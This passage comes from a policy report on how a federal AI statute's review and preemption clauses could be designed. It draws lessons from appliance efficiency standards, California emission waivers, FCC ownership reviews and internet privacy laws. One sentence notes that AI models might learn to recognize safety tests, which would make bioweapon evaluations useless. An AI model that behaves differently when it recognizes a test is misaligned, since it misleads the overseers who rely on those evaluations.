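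At the auditors' request, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does much of DOE's technical analysis, estimated the cost of the delays. For refrigerators and freezers, central air conditioners, water heaters and clothes washers alone, it found at least $28 billion in lost savings by 2030, after subtracting the higher price of better appliances. DOE's slowness caused that loss, and preemption kept states from recovering any of it. California, at least, would probably have tried, since it was already setting standards for products outside the federal law, such as the power supplies of laptops and mobile phones.

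Nobody could tell the auditors exactly why DOE was so late. Program staff blamed slow legal reviews, the department's lawyers blamed badly written drafts from the staff, and DOE kept no records that could settle the disagreement. In 1994 it had tried to catch up by proposing standards for eight products at once, but it withdrew the proposal after strong industry objections and more than 5,000 responses. Congress then imposed a one-year moratorium on new standards.

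In 1996 DOE adopted a "Process Rule" that ranked its work by potential energy savings, regardless of statutory deadlines. DOE ignored low-priority products. This made some sense for an agency with a small budget, but it meant deliberately missing some deadlines.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) shows how much work DOE could save by ranking revisions by their expected energy savings. If DOE had dropped every revision between 2013 and 2017 that it expected to save less than 0.3 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years, it would have avoided 14 of 26 rulemakings and lost only 8% of the energy savings. (The country uses about 100 quadrillion a year.) But the 2007 law puts more than 60 product categories on the same six-year schedule, regardless of their importance.

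An AI regulator would have a weaker excuse for missing review deadlines, because the FRONTIER Act requires two recurring reviews, not sixty. If Congress added reviews of other definitions and duties, it could schedule the most urgent ones first, or let the agency postpone minor ones after publicly explaining why.

### What the lawsuits achieved

In September 2005, 15 states, New York City and several advocacy groups sued DOE over the backlog. The case ended in 2006 with a settlement enforceable by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The *Consent Decree* set deadlines for 22 categories of product, the last of them June 30, 2011. Under that schedule, DOE issued new standards on time for products including room air conditioners and clothes dryers, in April 2011, and central air conditioners, that June.

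Then the six-year reviews started to come due, and DOE fell behind again. *Missed Deadlines for Appliance Standards* (2019), a tally by the advocacy group Appliance Standards Awareness Project, listed 16 overdue standards in January 2019, and the 2020 edition listed 26. Offutt reports that by August 2021 DOE itself counted 33 late rulemakings, 25 of which were six-year reviews.

States and advocacy groups had sued again in late 2020, this time over 25 categories. DOE dealt with five while the cases were pending. A *Consent Decree* (2022) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York set dates for the other 20, from June 2023 to November 2024. NRDC, one of the plaintiffs, said in its announcement *DOE Must Implement Delayed Efficiency Standards* that updating those 20 standards would save about $650 billion on utility bills through 2050.

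The table gives a rough tally of both rounds. The 2006 decree set only one date for most products, even where DOE had missed two deadlines, so about seven of the 23 missing rules never got a date.

| What happened | 34 rules due by January 2007 | 25 categories in the 2020 suits |
|---|---|---|
| DOE acted on time | 0 | 0 |
| DOE acted late, without a court schedule or pending deadline suit | 11 | 0 |
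| DOE acted, or got a court date, after a suit | About 16 | 25 |
| Neither a rule nor a court date | About 7 | 0 |

Of these 59 duties, DOE performed none on time, about a fifth late but without a suit, and about 70% only after a lawsuit. It did not perform about an eighth. These figures make DOE look somewhat worse than it was, because plaintiffs sue only over missed deadlines. About half of DOE's categories were not overdue in 2021, but some of those weren't due yet, so DOE probably did well under half of its six-year reviews on schedule.

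Deadlines that a citizen can enforce in court are therefore worth having, but enforcement is slow. The last deadline in the first decree fell almost six years after the plaintiffs sued, and the last in the second fell four years after. DOE has also missed some court-ordered deadlines, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A lawsuit over a deadline also can't force an agency to write a better standard, only to make a decision. Under the 2022 *Consent Decree*, DOE decides the substance of each rule and can comply by finding that no change is needed. DOE left the standard unchanged in all five categories it dealt with during the suits. That may have been right, since two of the five were metal halide lamp fixtures and fluorescent lamp ballasts, and buyers were already switching to LEDs. An Under Secretary who wanted to do nothing about AI could satisfy a court order the same way,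 though this kind of law would at least require a defensible analysis to support the finding.

Manufacturers' trade groups joined both cases, mostly on the plaintiffs' side. One expert on GAO's panel explained that manufacturers can't plan product redesigns if they don't know when the next standard is coming. AI developers might value a reliable revision date for similar reasons, even if they would prefer a mild revision.

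### A standard that can only get stricter

The "anti-backsliding" rule bars DOE from setting a standard that allows an appliance to use more energy than the current standard allows. Because of this rule, Congress can require frequent reviews without giving each new administration a chance to weaken the standards.

The rule against weakening standards held up in an early court case. In January 2001, just before President Clinton left office, DOE raised the efficiency standard for central air conditioners by about 30%. The Bush administration delayed that standard and replaced it with a 20% increase. In 2004, the federal appeals court in New York held that the replacement was illegal because the rule protected the stricter standard from the day DOE published it, not the day it took effect.

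That left rules that DOE had finished but not published. Officials signed four in late 2016, the next administration held them back, and DOE published them only in January 2020, after a court order. Utility Dive reported that DOE later withdrew another such rule, on electric motors, after signing it and releasing it to the public but before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. DOE had expected the rule to save businesses up to $56 billion over 30 years of sales. A statute could avoid this dispute by making a rule final when the responsible official signs and posts it.

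In May 2025 DOE began a much broader attempt to weaken the standards. It announced 24 actions, including 21 proposed rules and two final rules that have since removed products from regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service, DOE argues that the anti-backsliding rule protects only the levels that Congress wrote into the statute, not the stricter ones that DOE added later. If courts accept that argument, any administration could remove the protections that reviews have added since 1987. The argument is hard to reconcile with the 2004 decision, which protected a level set by DOE.

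The two deregulated products are a reminder of the railroad problem. Federal law preempts state rules only for the products it covers, so states can presumably regulate these two again, but they still can't set a stricter standard for dishwashers, even if the federal one is weak.

A rule against weakening would be harder to write for AI than for appliances. Appliance standards are mostly expressed as a number, such as kilowatt-hours per year, so it is easy to tell which of two standards is stricter. But a requirement to test models for help with bioweapons might become useless as models learn to recognize tests. Replacing it with close monitoring might be an improvement, even though some developers could call the change stricter and some critics could call it weaker. A workable clause would let the agency replace a requirement if it found, with evidence, that the new one protected the public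 at least as well. The FRONTIER Act's one-way rule runs in the opposite direction, since its compute threshold can only rise.

### How Congress and the courts undid finished updates

The anti-backsliding rule restricts DOE but not Congress, which in 2025 canceled three finished updates, for gas-fired instantaneous water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets both houses cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority, with no filibuster in the Senate. Once a rule is canceled, the agency may not issue one that is "substantially the same" unless a later statute authorizes it.

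Courts have thrown out or reopened other updates. In June 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a decision upholding the furnace and water heater standards and told the lower court to reconsider because the administration planned to revise the standards, according to Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules*. In August a federal appeals court threw out the 2024 standards for stoves and ovens. KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens* reported that DOE had improperly bypassed public comment. DOE had used a fast procedure meant for standards that manufacturers and advocates recommend jointly.

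So within two years of the second decree's last deadline, Congress or a court had undone all or part of the updates in at least four of the decree's 20 categories. In each case the older, weaker standard remained, and states still could not set a stricter one.

The decree's dates contributed to this. Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to overturn rules from the last months of the previous Congress. The decree gave DOE until November 30, 2024 to finish the rules on walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators, and DOE published one in late December and the other in January. If the deadlines had fallen a year earlier, Congress could not have used the Act against either rule. An AI statute should therefore schedule its reviews for the first half of a presidential term.

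Timing won't help if the review is late, though, and Congress could cancel updates to the FRONTIER Act's framework requirements by the same kind of vote. Congress could add a provision lifting the bar on state law for the subject of any update it cancels. Members would then be choosing between the updated federal rule and state rules, whereas in 2025 they could keep the old federal rule and still bar state rules.

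In July, the Department of Energy (DOE) proposed a revised Process Rule, under which a new standard would generally have to cut a product's energy use by 10% or save at least 2 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years (*Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates*, 2026). Manufacturers like the prospect of a more predictable process but don't want DOE to apply the changes "retroactively to standards already finalized" (Walton, *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*, 2026).

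H.R. 4626, the *Don't Mess With My Home Appliances Act*, which the House passed in February 2026, would go further and end the six-year reviews. It provides only that the Secretary "may" propose new standards, and it would also let DOE revoke existing ones. The Senate had not passed it by late August. As long as preemption remained, states would have to wait for an agency with no duty to act.

### California's washing machine petition

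A state that finds a federal appliance standard too weak can ask DOE for a waiver. Under DOE's regulations, the state must prove that its own rule is needed to meet "unusual and compelling" state or local interests in energy or water, which the statute defines as substantially different from those in the country generally. The state can still lose if manufacturers show that its rule would significantly burden national production or take a useful feature off the market. If DOE grants the waiver, the state must ordinarily wait three more years before enforcing its rule.

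GAO found that by 2007, DOE had received only one petition in the twenty years since Congress tightened the test. It came in September 2005 from California, which is short of water and had adopted limits on how much water a home washing machine could use. There was no federal water limit at the time. DOE refused the petition in December 2006, partly because it thought the rule would drive top-loading washers off the market.

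In October 2009 the Ninth Circuit rejected DOE's reasons for denying California's waiver petition and sent the petition back. California had applied four years earlier, and it still never got the waiver. In the meantime Congress had set a national water limit, weaker than California's, to start in 2011. In 2009 Massachusetts asked for permission to set a stricter furnace standard, and DOE refused that as well.

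Two petitions are too few to establish a refusal rate. The lack of others is probably more informative, since many states were unhappy enough with DOE's delays to sue over them, but very few thought a waiver was worth the effort. The waiver process would be a poor model for AI because, as with the railroad law's exception for local hazards, a state could hardly ever show that its danger was unusual.

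### Why car emission waivers worked better

The Clean Air Act also bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, with an exception for California. California was regulating exhaust before Congress did, and in 1967 Congress let it continue if it got a federal waiver for its standards. The EPA has granted more than a hundred waivers, by California's count. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly.

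California does better under this law mainly because its opponents carry the burden of proof. The EPA must grant a waiver unless it finds that California was arbitrary in judging its standards to be at least as protective as the federal ones overall, that California doesn't need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that its standards are inconsistent with the federal requirements on matters such as the time carmakers need to comply. The EPA has also usually asked whether California needs a separate emissions program at all, given its smog, rather than whether it needs each new rule. Having found that need for 1970, the EPA was likely to find it again.

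The Clean Air Act also limits the patchwork that manufacturers fear to at most two sets of standards, the federal one and California's. Under the appliance law, fifty states could in principle win fifty different waivers, so Congress had more reason to make each one hard to get. And California has a large air pollution agency with decades of experience, which few other states could match on any subject.

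The need test has still caused trouble when the harm is global. In 2008 the EPA refused a waiver for California's greenhouse gas standards because climate change affects the whole country, and the next administration reversed the decision in 2009. The EPA withdrew a later waiver in 2019 on similar grounds and restored it in 2022. An AI statute that borrowed this design should leave out the need test, because a hostile official would use it to refuse every request.

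Congress could name California as the only state that may exceed the federal AI standard, and let other states copy California's rules. Developers would object that California would end up setting the national rule. That objection is serious for state training requirements but much weaker for state audit and disclosure requirements, which section 9 of the FRONTIER Act preempts.

### The votes of 2025

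In May 2025 Congress voted to cancel three of California's waivers. One covered a rule, which eleven other states had adopted, that all new cars sold in the state be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid by 2035. The other two covered electric truck sales and pollution from heavy diesel engines. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12.

Congress again used the Congressional Review Act, though it was doubtful that the Act applied. The Act covers agency rules, and GAO had concluded that a waiver isn't a rule. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, agreed. Republican senators voted to go ahead anyway, and the resolution on cars passed 51 to 44. Under ordinary Senate procedure, opponents could have forced a 60-vote requirement.

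The EPA had granted the waiver for electric trucks as early as the spring of 2023, but it had never formally submitted the waivers to Congress as rules. The new administration did so in February 2025, which started the time limit for a vote. If that maneuver is lawful, an earlier waiver can be overturned despite its age. California and ten other states sued the day Trump signed, arguing that Congress had misused the Act.

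Before 2025, it was the EPA that refused or withdrew waivers, and a later EPA could reverse those decisions. A canceled waiver is harder to restore because the EPA may not issue anything substantially the same. Because of the copying clause, eleven other states also lost their car rules when California did.

A statute can't stop Congress from changing its mind, but it can be written so that the change requires an ordinary bill. California's standards depended on a federal agency's approval, which Congress could cancel. If an AI statute itself put a state's stricter standard into effect 110 days after the state files it, unless the Under Secretary objects with reasons, there would be no federal approval to submit to Congress. Opponents would have to amend the statute, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate.

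## Broadcast ownership and small-business rules: what required review achieves

The Department of Energy revised many overdue appliance standards only because outsiders could sue over its deadlines. Two other federal review duties, neither about preemption, show how much such pressure matters. Section 202(h) of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to review its limits on how many radio and television stations one company may own. The FCC usually finishes these reviews late and then has to defend them in court. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review rules that weigh heavily on small businesses within ten years of issuing them. Many agencies have barely attempted these reviews.

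### Eight review cycles at the FCC

Section 202(h) originally required a review every two years, and Congress changed the interval to four years in 2004. The FCC must decide whether each rule is still "necessary in the public interest as the result of competition" and must "repeal or modify" any that no longer serves the public interest. The act sets no deadline for finishing a review, and the FCC has treated the year in each review's name as the year to begin it. The table draws partly on the history in the Eighth Circuit's *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC*, decided in July 2025.

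| Review due | Finished | What changed | What courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2000 | Very little | D.C. Circuit struck down one retained rule and sent another back (2002) |
| 2000 | January 2001 | Very little | No major ruling |
| 2002 | 2003 | FCC loosened several limits | Third Circuit sent most of the changes back (2004) |
| 2006 | 2008 | FCC loosened the ban on owning a newspaper and a station in the same city | Third Circuit struck down that change (2011) |
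| 2010 | Never separately; FCC merged it into the 2014 review | Nothing | Third Circuit criticized the delay (2016) |
| 2014 | 2016, revised 2017 | FCC kept most rules, then loosened some under a new chair | Third Circuit undid the 2017 changes (2019); Supreme Court restored them (2021) |
| 2018 | December 2023 | FCC tightened one rule and kept the rest almost unchanged | Eighth Circuit struck down the tightening and one retained rule (2025) |
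| 2022 | Vote planned for December 17, 2026 | Draft would replace fixed local limits with case-by-case review | None yet |

The FCC has eliminated some ownership rules through the review process, which is partly why only three are still subject to section 202(h). But the numerical limits on local radio ownership that Congress wrote in 1996 have not changed. One company may still own up to eight stations in a market with at least 45.

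Broadcasters gave the FCC evidence that the share of people aged 12 and over who listen to online audio each month had risen from 5% in 2000 to 75% in 2023. The FCC kept its radio ownership limits anyway, reasoning that only broadcast radio reaches people who have neither a subscription nor an internet connection. The Eighth Circuit upheld that decision, though the judges said they might have seen the market differently. The FCC carried out a real review, which shouldn't count as a failure just because it left the limits unchanged.

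The outcome has also depended on who runs the FCC. In 2023 the majority left streaming services out of its analysis of competition. By 2026 the FCC had a different majority. Its draft order of November 2026 takes streaming into account, according to *FCC Outlines 'More Flexible Approach' in Approving Broadcast Ownership Transactions* (Butts, 2026). *FCC to Consider Ending Bright-Line Local Ownership Restrictions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order would turn the existing caps into "baselines" that a company could exceed with the FCC's approval.

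### Why the reviews ran late

The FCC blamed "deficiencies in the record" for not finishing the 2010 review. Litigation then slowed the 2018 review. The first comment period closed in April 2019, but the courts were still deciding what the FCC could do after the 2014 review. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in April 2021, the comments were out of date, and the FCC had to ask for new ones.

That second comment period ended in October 2021, and the FCC still took more than two years to decide. The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade group, asked the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a legal duty. The Eighth Circuit later wrote that the FCC issued its decision "under threat of potential mandamus". The review requirement was therefore enforceable even though it set no deadline for finishing, but only after about five years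 and only because a well-funded trade group wanted an answer.

The next review went no faster. The FCC first asked for comments in December 2022 and made no proposals until September 2025, in its *2022 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2025). If the commissioners vote as planned, they will finish the 2022 review in the year the 2026 review is due to start.

### When the evidence for a rule gets old

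Under the Top-Four Prohibition, a company could not own two of the four most-watched television stations in a market without special permission. The FCC kept this rule in 2023, partly because it believed the top four stations were the most likely to produce local news. The only relevant evidence it cited was its own 2003 report, which relied on an older study. The Eighth Circuit held that this evidence was not enough. The FCC had also failed to explain why it preferred an eight-year-old analysis of competition to a newer study that broadcasters had submitted.

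This is about as close as a court comes to declaring a rule outdated. The judges only had to compare the FCC's reasons with its evidence, not decide how many stations a company should be allowed to own. They could do this because the FCC had to make a decision under a stated test and publish its reasons.

The court also gave the FCC 90 days to find better evidence in the existing record, after which the prohibition would end. It based its authority to do this on the 2002 decision in which the D.C. Circuit reasoned that section 202(h) would lose much of its "bite" if courts could only order the FCC to reconsider.

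An unfinished review has no such consequence, because the old rules stay in force during the review. In the 2016 case, some broadcasters asked the Third Circuit to strike down all the ownership rules as a penalty for the FCC's delay. The court considered that far too drastic but warned that further delay might justify it.

Repeal would be the wrong default for a preemptive AI law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would still bar states from replacing a repealed requirement, so developers would have reason to attack the evidence for every requirement. The fallback suggested for the railroad clause, which makes an old federal rule a minimum that states may exceed, would suit a badly reasoned review as well as a late one.

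### Are reviews biased toward repeal?

While reviewing the Top-Four Prohibition, the FCC found a loophole. A company that already owned one top station could acquire another's network programs and show them on a low-power station or a secondary digital channel. The FCC closed the loophole in 2023, but the Eighth Circuit undid the change. The court said that section 202(h) requires the FCC to decide first whether a rule is still necessary. If it is, the review ends. If it isn't, the FCC may repeal or loosen the rule but not tighten it, since tightening an unnecessary rule would make no sense.

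The Third Circuit had read the same words differently in 2004, holding that the FCC could make rules more or less strict. It also read "necessary" to mean useful, not indispensable. Nearly thirty years after Congress wrote section 202(h), the courts still disagree about whether a review can make a rule stricter.

Section 610 also favors repeal, since it has agencies consider how they could reduce a rule's effect on small businesses. Yet in the law's first 25 years, agencies that did these reviews added to the burden on small businesses much more often than they reduced it. The appliance law, which allows changes only toward greater efficiency, has produced stricter standards. Any bias in periodic review toward loosening or tightening rules comes from the question Congress tells the agency to answer and from what the agency may do with the answer.

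The FRONTIER Act's threshold review allows only increases, so it is as one-sided as the Eighth Circuit's version of section 202(h). The framework review lets the Under Secretary "update" requirements, which should permit stricter ones. A company could still cite the Eighth Circuit to argue that a requirement the Under Secretary finds adequate can't be changed. The cigarette litigation is a reason to include an explicit power to add, remove or replace requirements, and that power would help here too.

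### Section 610 and the reviews that agencies skip

Each year, agencies must publish a list of the rules they plan to review under section 610. Many put their notices in the Unified Agenda, a government-wide catalogue of regulatory work. GAO's *Regulatory Reform*, testimony to Congress in 1998, reported that agencies had marked only 21 of more than 4,600 entries in the November 1996 edition as section 610 reviews. Most entries concerned rules that agencies were still developing, so this share isn't a compliance rate, but 21 is a very small number for the whole federal government.

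One reason is that agencies can interpret the duty narrowly. Section 610 applies to rules with a "significant economic impact upon a substantial number of small entities", but the act defines neither "significant" nor "substantial". It is also unclear whether a rule must have had that effect when the agency issued it or only at the time of the review. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1999) found that agencies interpreted the requirement differently and that some listed no reviews at all.

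Since 1996, a small business harmed by a rule has been able to ask a court to check the agency's compliance with section 610. That right seems to have made little difference. A business that won would get a review, which might leave the rule unchanged, so few small firms would pay a lawyer to sue. Broadcasters, by contrast, could make a lot of money from mergers if the FCC loosened its rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* concludes that agencies are unlikely to do many more section 610 reviews without tracking, political oversight and a meaningful way to enforce the duty.

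The evidence on reviews in general is better. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) examined nine agencies that together issued almost 60% of final federal regulations. They completed more than 1,300 reviews of existing rules from 2001 through 2006. But mandatory reviews most often led to no change, and agencies reported that the reviews they chose to do led to further action more often.

Mandates may still be useful. Agencies choose to review rules that they already suspect need changing, while a mandate also covers rules that nobody has complained about. But a bill's sponsors shouldn't expect a review clause alone to produce many revisions. The FCC's biggest recent change to its ownership rules came outside the four-year reviews. In November 2026 the FCC (2026) repealed the national cap, which had stopped any company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of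 the national audience.

GAO (2007) recommended that agencies decide, while writing a rule, what data they will need to judge it later. The credit reporting trial began without that decision. An AI regulator that required tests for cyber capabilities could define failure at the outset, for example as two incidents in a year involving abilities that the tests had missed. Developers would have to report those incidents anyway, so the evidence would be ready when the review began.

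### Would yearly reviews mean endless lawsuits?

The FCC's record is a good argument against frequent review. Every review since 2002 has ended up in court, and disputes that began with the 2003 order continued until 2021. Companies had to plan around rules that might disappear. The FCC also spent years defending old decisions when it could have been collecting evidence for new ones.

Yearly AI reviews would give courts even less time to rule before the next review. The Eighth Circuit decided the broadcasters' case 19 months after the FCC issued its order. At that speed, a court would still be considering one AI review when the Under Secretary finished the next, and might then dismiss the case as moot.

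But the experience with section 610 suggests that removing the threat of a lawsuit would be worse, because agencies would skip reviews. Congress could instead limit what people may sue over. The yearly review could be a short published statement that a plaintiff could challenge only for being late. Every second year, the Under Secretary would issue a full decision with reasons, which a court could test against the evidence. Sending all these cases to one appeals court would prevent a split like the current one between the Third and Eighth Circuits.

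### Who could sue if the Under Secretary skipped a review

Suppose the FRONTIER Act becomes law at the end of 2026. The Under Secretary issues framework requirements in June 2027, does not do the yearly review of them in 2028, and announces no threshold decision by the end of that year. Anyone would notice the missing threshold decision, but the missed review could go unnoticed because the Under Secretary does not have to publish it.

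State attorneys general could sue developers under the bill, but a suit against the Under Secretary would probably have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to specific actions that the agency must take. A published decision due every two years clearly qualifies. A yearly review probably does too, though a court could accept a one-page memo as compliance.

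The harder problem is standing, the constitutional rule that a plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that a court can remedy. A developer just above the compute threshold would meet it easily. It pays for reports that it might not have to file if the Under Secretary raised the threshold, so a late decision could directly cost it money. The easiest lawsuit to bring would therefore come from a developer that wants fewer companies covered.

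People who want stricter rules would struggle to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who neither prescribed nor used an abortion drug could not challenge FDA decisions that they thought made it too easy to get. Someone who fears that another company's model might help a terrorist is in a similar position. Broadcasting is different because a merger can change what people in a particular city watch, and courts have let viewers challenge broadcast licenses since the 1960s. Appliance standards are different too, because they affect household bills.

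A research group might have a better chance of suing over the threshold decision. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that a statute required a political group to disclose. The researchers could claim a similar injury if the Under Secretary failed to publish the decision and they needed it for their work. They could not make that claim about the framework review, which is another reason to require the Under Secretary to publish the review.

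States couldn't sue to force the review just because section 9 blocks their laws. Section 9 would block them whether or not the Under Secretary did the review, so ordering the review wouldn't cure that injury. California would have to show some other harm, such as a likely attack on its own computer systems, and persuade a judge that the review might prevent it.

A clause that lifted the bar on state law after a missed review would avoid most of these difficulties, because it would be up to a developer that objected to go to court and show that the review had happened on time.

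## Email, spam and children's privacy: three technology laws compared

A review clause is useful only if the reviewing agency has the power to change what has become outdated. Congress gave agencies very different amounts of that power in three internet laws. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA) left it to Congress to revise the rules on police access to email. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write detailed rules, but set two important limits in the statute. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 settled the main question about commercial email and let the FTC adjust details. The laws also gave states very different amounts of room to make their own rules, which mattered about as much.

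### Email older than 180 days

In 1986 people dialed in to a server and downloaded their messages. Congress assumed that anyone who left email on the server had abandoned it, "like trash on a street corner", in Representative Kevin Yoder's words (The Intercept, 2016).

*Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (18 U.S.C. § 2703) requires police to get a warrant to make a provider hand over a message it has stored for 180 days or less. For an older message, they can use a subpoena, or a court order that requires less evidence than a warrant. If they have no warrant, they must notify the customer, though they can often delay the notice. Once people began keeping years of email online, Congress's 180-day cutoff left most of a typical inbox with the weaker protection.

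The drafters of the 1986 act expected it to need an update after a decade or perhaps two, according to Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), but they included no review or expiry date. In 1995 Congress lost some of its ability to notice that the act needed updating when it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on the act.

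Congress has repeatedly amended the section without removing the 180-day line. The notes in the U.S. Code list 14 laws that have amended it since 1986. A 1994 law raised the standard for court orders, and a 2018 law dealt with requests involving foreign governments. Many of the others gave investigators something they wanted.

### A court ruling and a 419 to 0 vote

A court did much of the updating instead. Investigators had obtained 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails without a warrant (EPIC, *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email*, 2010). In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, and that the act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed such searches. The Sixth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to decide the question, according to Welty's *Big News about Law Enforcement Access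 to Email* (2010). Warshak's fraud conviction still stood because the government had relied on the act (JURIST, *Federal appeals court rules valid search warrant required for e-mail search*, 2010).

The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but it changed practice nationwide. The Century Foundation noted that the FBI came to require a warrant for email content and most providers refused to release messages without one. The outdated statute therefore did less damage than its text suggests.

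Most technology laws won't get that kind of help from the courts. Warshak could invoke a constitutional right against the government, but someone who thinks an AI testing requirement is too weak has no such right against a developer. Courts are also slow. According to Brookings, a case about thermal imaging took more than nine years to go from the search to the Supreme Court's decision, and one about phone location records took more than seven.

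In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for old email too (Reuters, *Email Privacy Bill Unanimously Passes U.S. House*, 2016). The next day Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said members of both parties had concerns about its effect on law enforcement, according to The Washington Times (2016). Senators then proposed amendments that would have expanded the government's surveillance powers, and by June the bill was probably dead (Shackford, *Bill to Require Warrants to Read Old Emails May Be Dead*, 2016). The House passed it unanimously again in 2017, but it still did not become law.

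Sponsors reintroduced the bill in the spring of 2026. One of them, Senator Ron Wyden, said that only an appeals court decision now prevents the government from accessing old email without a warrant (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2026). As of July, the House version was still in committee (PolicySoup, *Email Privacy Act*, 2026).

Even unanimous support in one chamber was not enough, because members could attach other measures to the bill. If only Congress can change an AI definition, an update could fail for the same reason.

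### What California could do about it

ECPA generally sets minimum privacy protections that states can exceed. Its section on court orders says that a state agency can't get an order that state law prohibits. California passed a stricter electronic privacy law in 2015. Since January 2016, that law has required state and local officials to get a warrant before searching an online account, unless the person consents or there is an emergency, according to ACLU of Northern California's *California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA)*.

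ECPA's rules on live interception work similarly. Federal law lets a person record a phone call if one party consents, but twelve states required everyone's consent in 2009, according to Schwartz's *Preemption and Privacy*.

Even under a federal floor, California can restrict its own police but not the FBI, so Californians still depend on *Warshak* and federal policy when a federal agent wants their old email. Frontier developers are private companies, so states would have more power over them than over federal agents if Congress left states free to use it.

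### How CAN-SPAM overtook California

On September 23, 2003, California approved *Restrictions On Unsolicited Commercial E-mail Advertisers* (2003), part of its Business and Professions Code. In the law, the state found that spam made up about 40% of American email traffic. From January 1, 2004, the law would have required marketers to have either a recipient's direct consent or an existing business relationship before sending advertisements to or from a California address.

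According to Archie's *Spam Gets Canned* (2003), marketers lobbied Congress to override the most disruptive parts of the law before that date. President Bush signed CAN-SPAM on December 16, twelve weeks after California acted, and it took effect on the day California's law would have. The federal act reversed California's default by letting marketers email anyone who had not asked them to stop. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* (2003) identified preemption as the main reason the act had so much industry support.

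CAN-SPAM preempts state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit falsity or deception. It also preserves general state laws, such as those on trespass, contracts and fraud (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Some states have used the exception for falsity and deception effectively. In 2025, for example, Washington's Supreme Court read the state's email law to prohibit any false or misleading subject line, including one that misstates when a sale ends. But no state can require senders to get consent for truthful marketing email.

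Congress let the FTC change some details of the CAN-SPAM Act. The FTC may alter the ten-business-day deadline for honoring a request to stop, and it may "expand or contract" the category of messages, such as receipts, that are exempt from most of the act. The second power is a useful precedent for an AI compute threshold because it works in both directions. Congress also asked the FTC to report on a standard label for commercial email, such as "ADV:", but barred it from using its general rulemaking power to require one.

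The FTC used its powers sparingly. In 2005 it proposed cutting the deadline for honoring opt-out requests from ten days to three, but it kept ten in its 2008 rule. That rule did bar senders from charging a fee or demanding extra personal information before honoring a request. In 2019 the FTC finished a review of the rule and left it unchanged.

### Did the law reduce spam?

Appelman (2004), in *New Federal Anti-Spam Law Sets Nationwide Standards for Commercial Email Messages*, called the act a "toothless tiger" within months of its start. The evidence on spam volume mostly supports him. The criminologist Alex Kigerl studied a large archive of spam in 2009 and found that the act had no observable effect on the amount sent or received. The FTC told Congress in 2005 that less spam was reaching inboxes, but it gave much of the credit to better filters. Around 2010, spam made up nearly 90% of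 email by one security company's count.

This doesn't show that California's law would have done better. Criminals sent much of that spam through hijacked computers, and they would have ignored a consent rule just as they ignored CAN-SPAM. The rule would have mattered more for ordinary retailers, who obey the law and send a lot of email. Canada adopted a consent rule in 2014, and the security company Cloudmark reported the next year that Canadians were receiving 29% less email. That figure comes from one company's before-and-after comparison, and it includes email that people may have wanted.

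California could have supplied better evidence a decade earlier, but Congress acted before the state's spam law took effect, so nobody could compare a consent rule in one large state with a right to opt out in the others. Congress would have less excuse for acting without such evidence on AI, since developers have had to comply with California's SB 53 since January 2026.

### Children's data and the FTC's open-ended power

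COPPA requires websites and online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from young children. Congress's list of what counts as personal information includes names and phone numbers, and ends with any other identifier that the FTC "determines" would let someone contact a particular person. The FTC issued its first rule in 2000.

By 2013 companies were tracking children without knowing their names, through cookies and IP addresses. That year the FTC added these "persistent identifiers" to the rule's definition of personal information, along with photographs and voice recordings. It also extended the rule to advertising networks that knowingly collected data through a children's site, and neither change required a vote in Congress.

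The 2025 revision added biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and faceprints. According to Jones Day's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule* (2025), it also requires a parent's separate consent for targeted advertising, so consent to a child's use of an app no longer covers such advertising.

COPPA is therefore the best example among the three of a law that stayed current, but its second update was slow. The FTC began its review in 2019 and did not propose changes until December 2023 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It finalized them on January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump took office and froze unpublished rules (Keller and Heckman's *FTC Finalizes Updates to Children’s Privacy Rule…Again* (2025)). The FTC published them in April and gave companies another year to comply, so the whole process took nearly seven years. Congress had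 required only one review, within the first five years, and the FTC kept the rule unchanged after it. The FTC chose on its own to conduct the reviews that led to revisions.

### The two limits that the FTC could not move

COPPA defines a child as someone under 13. The FTC can decide which data counts as personal, but it can't extend the parental consent rule to a 14-year-old.

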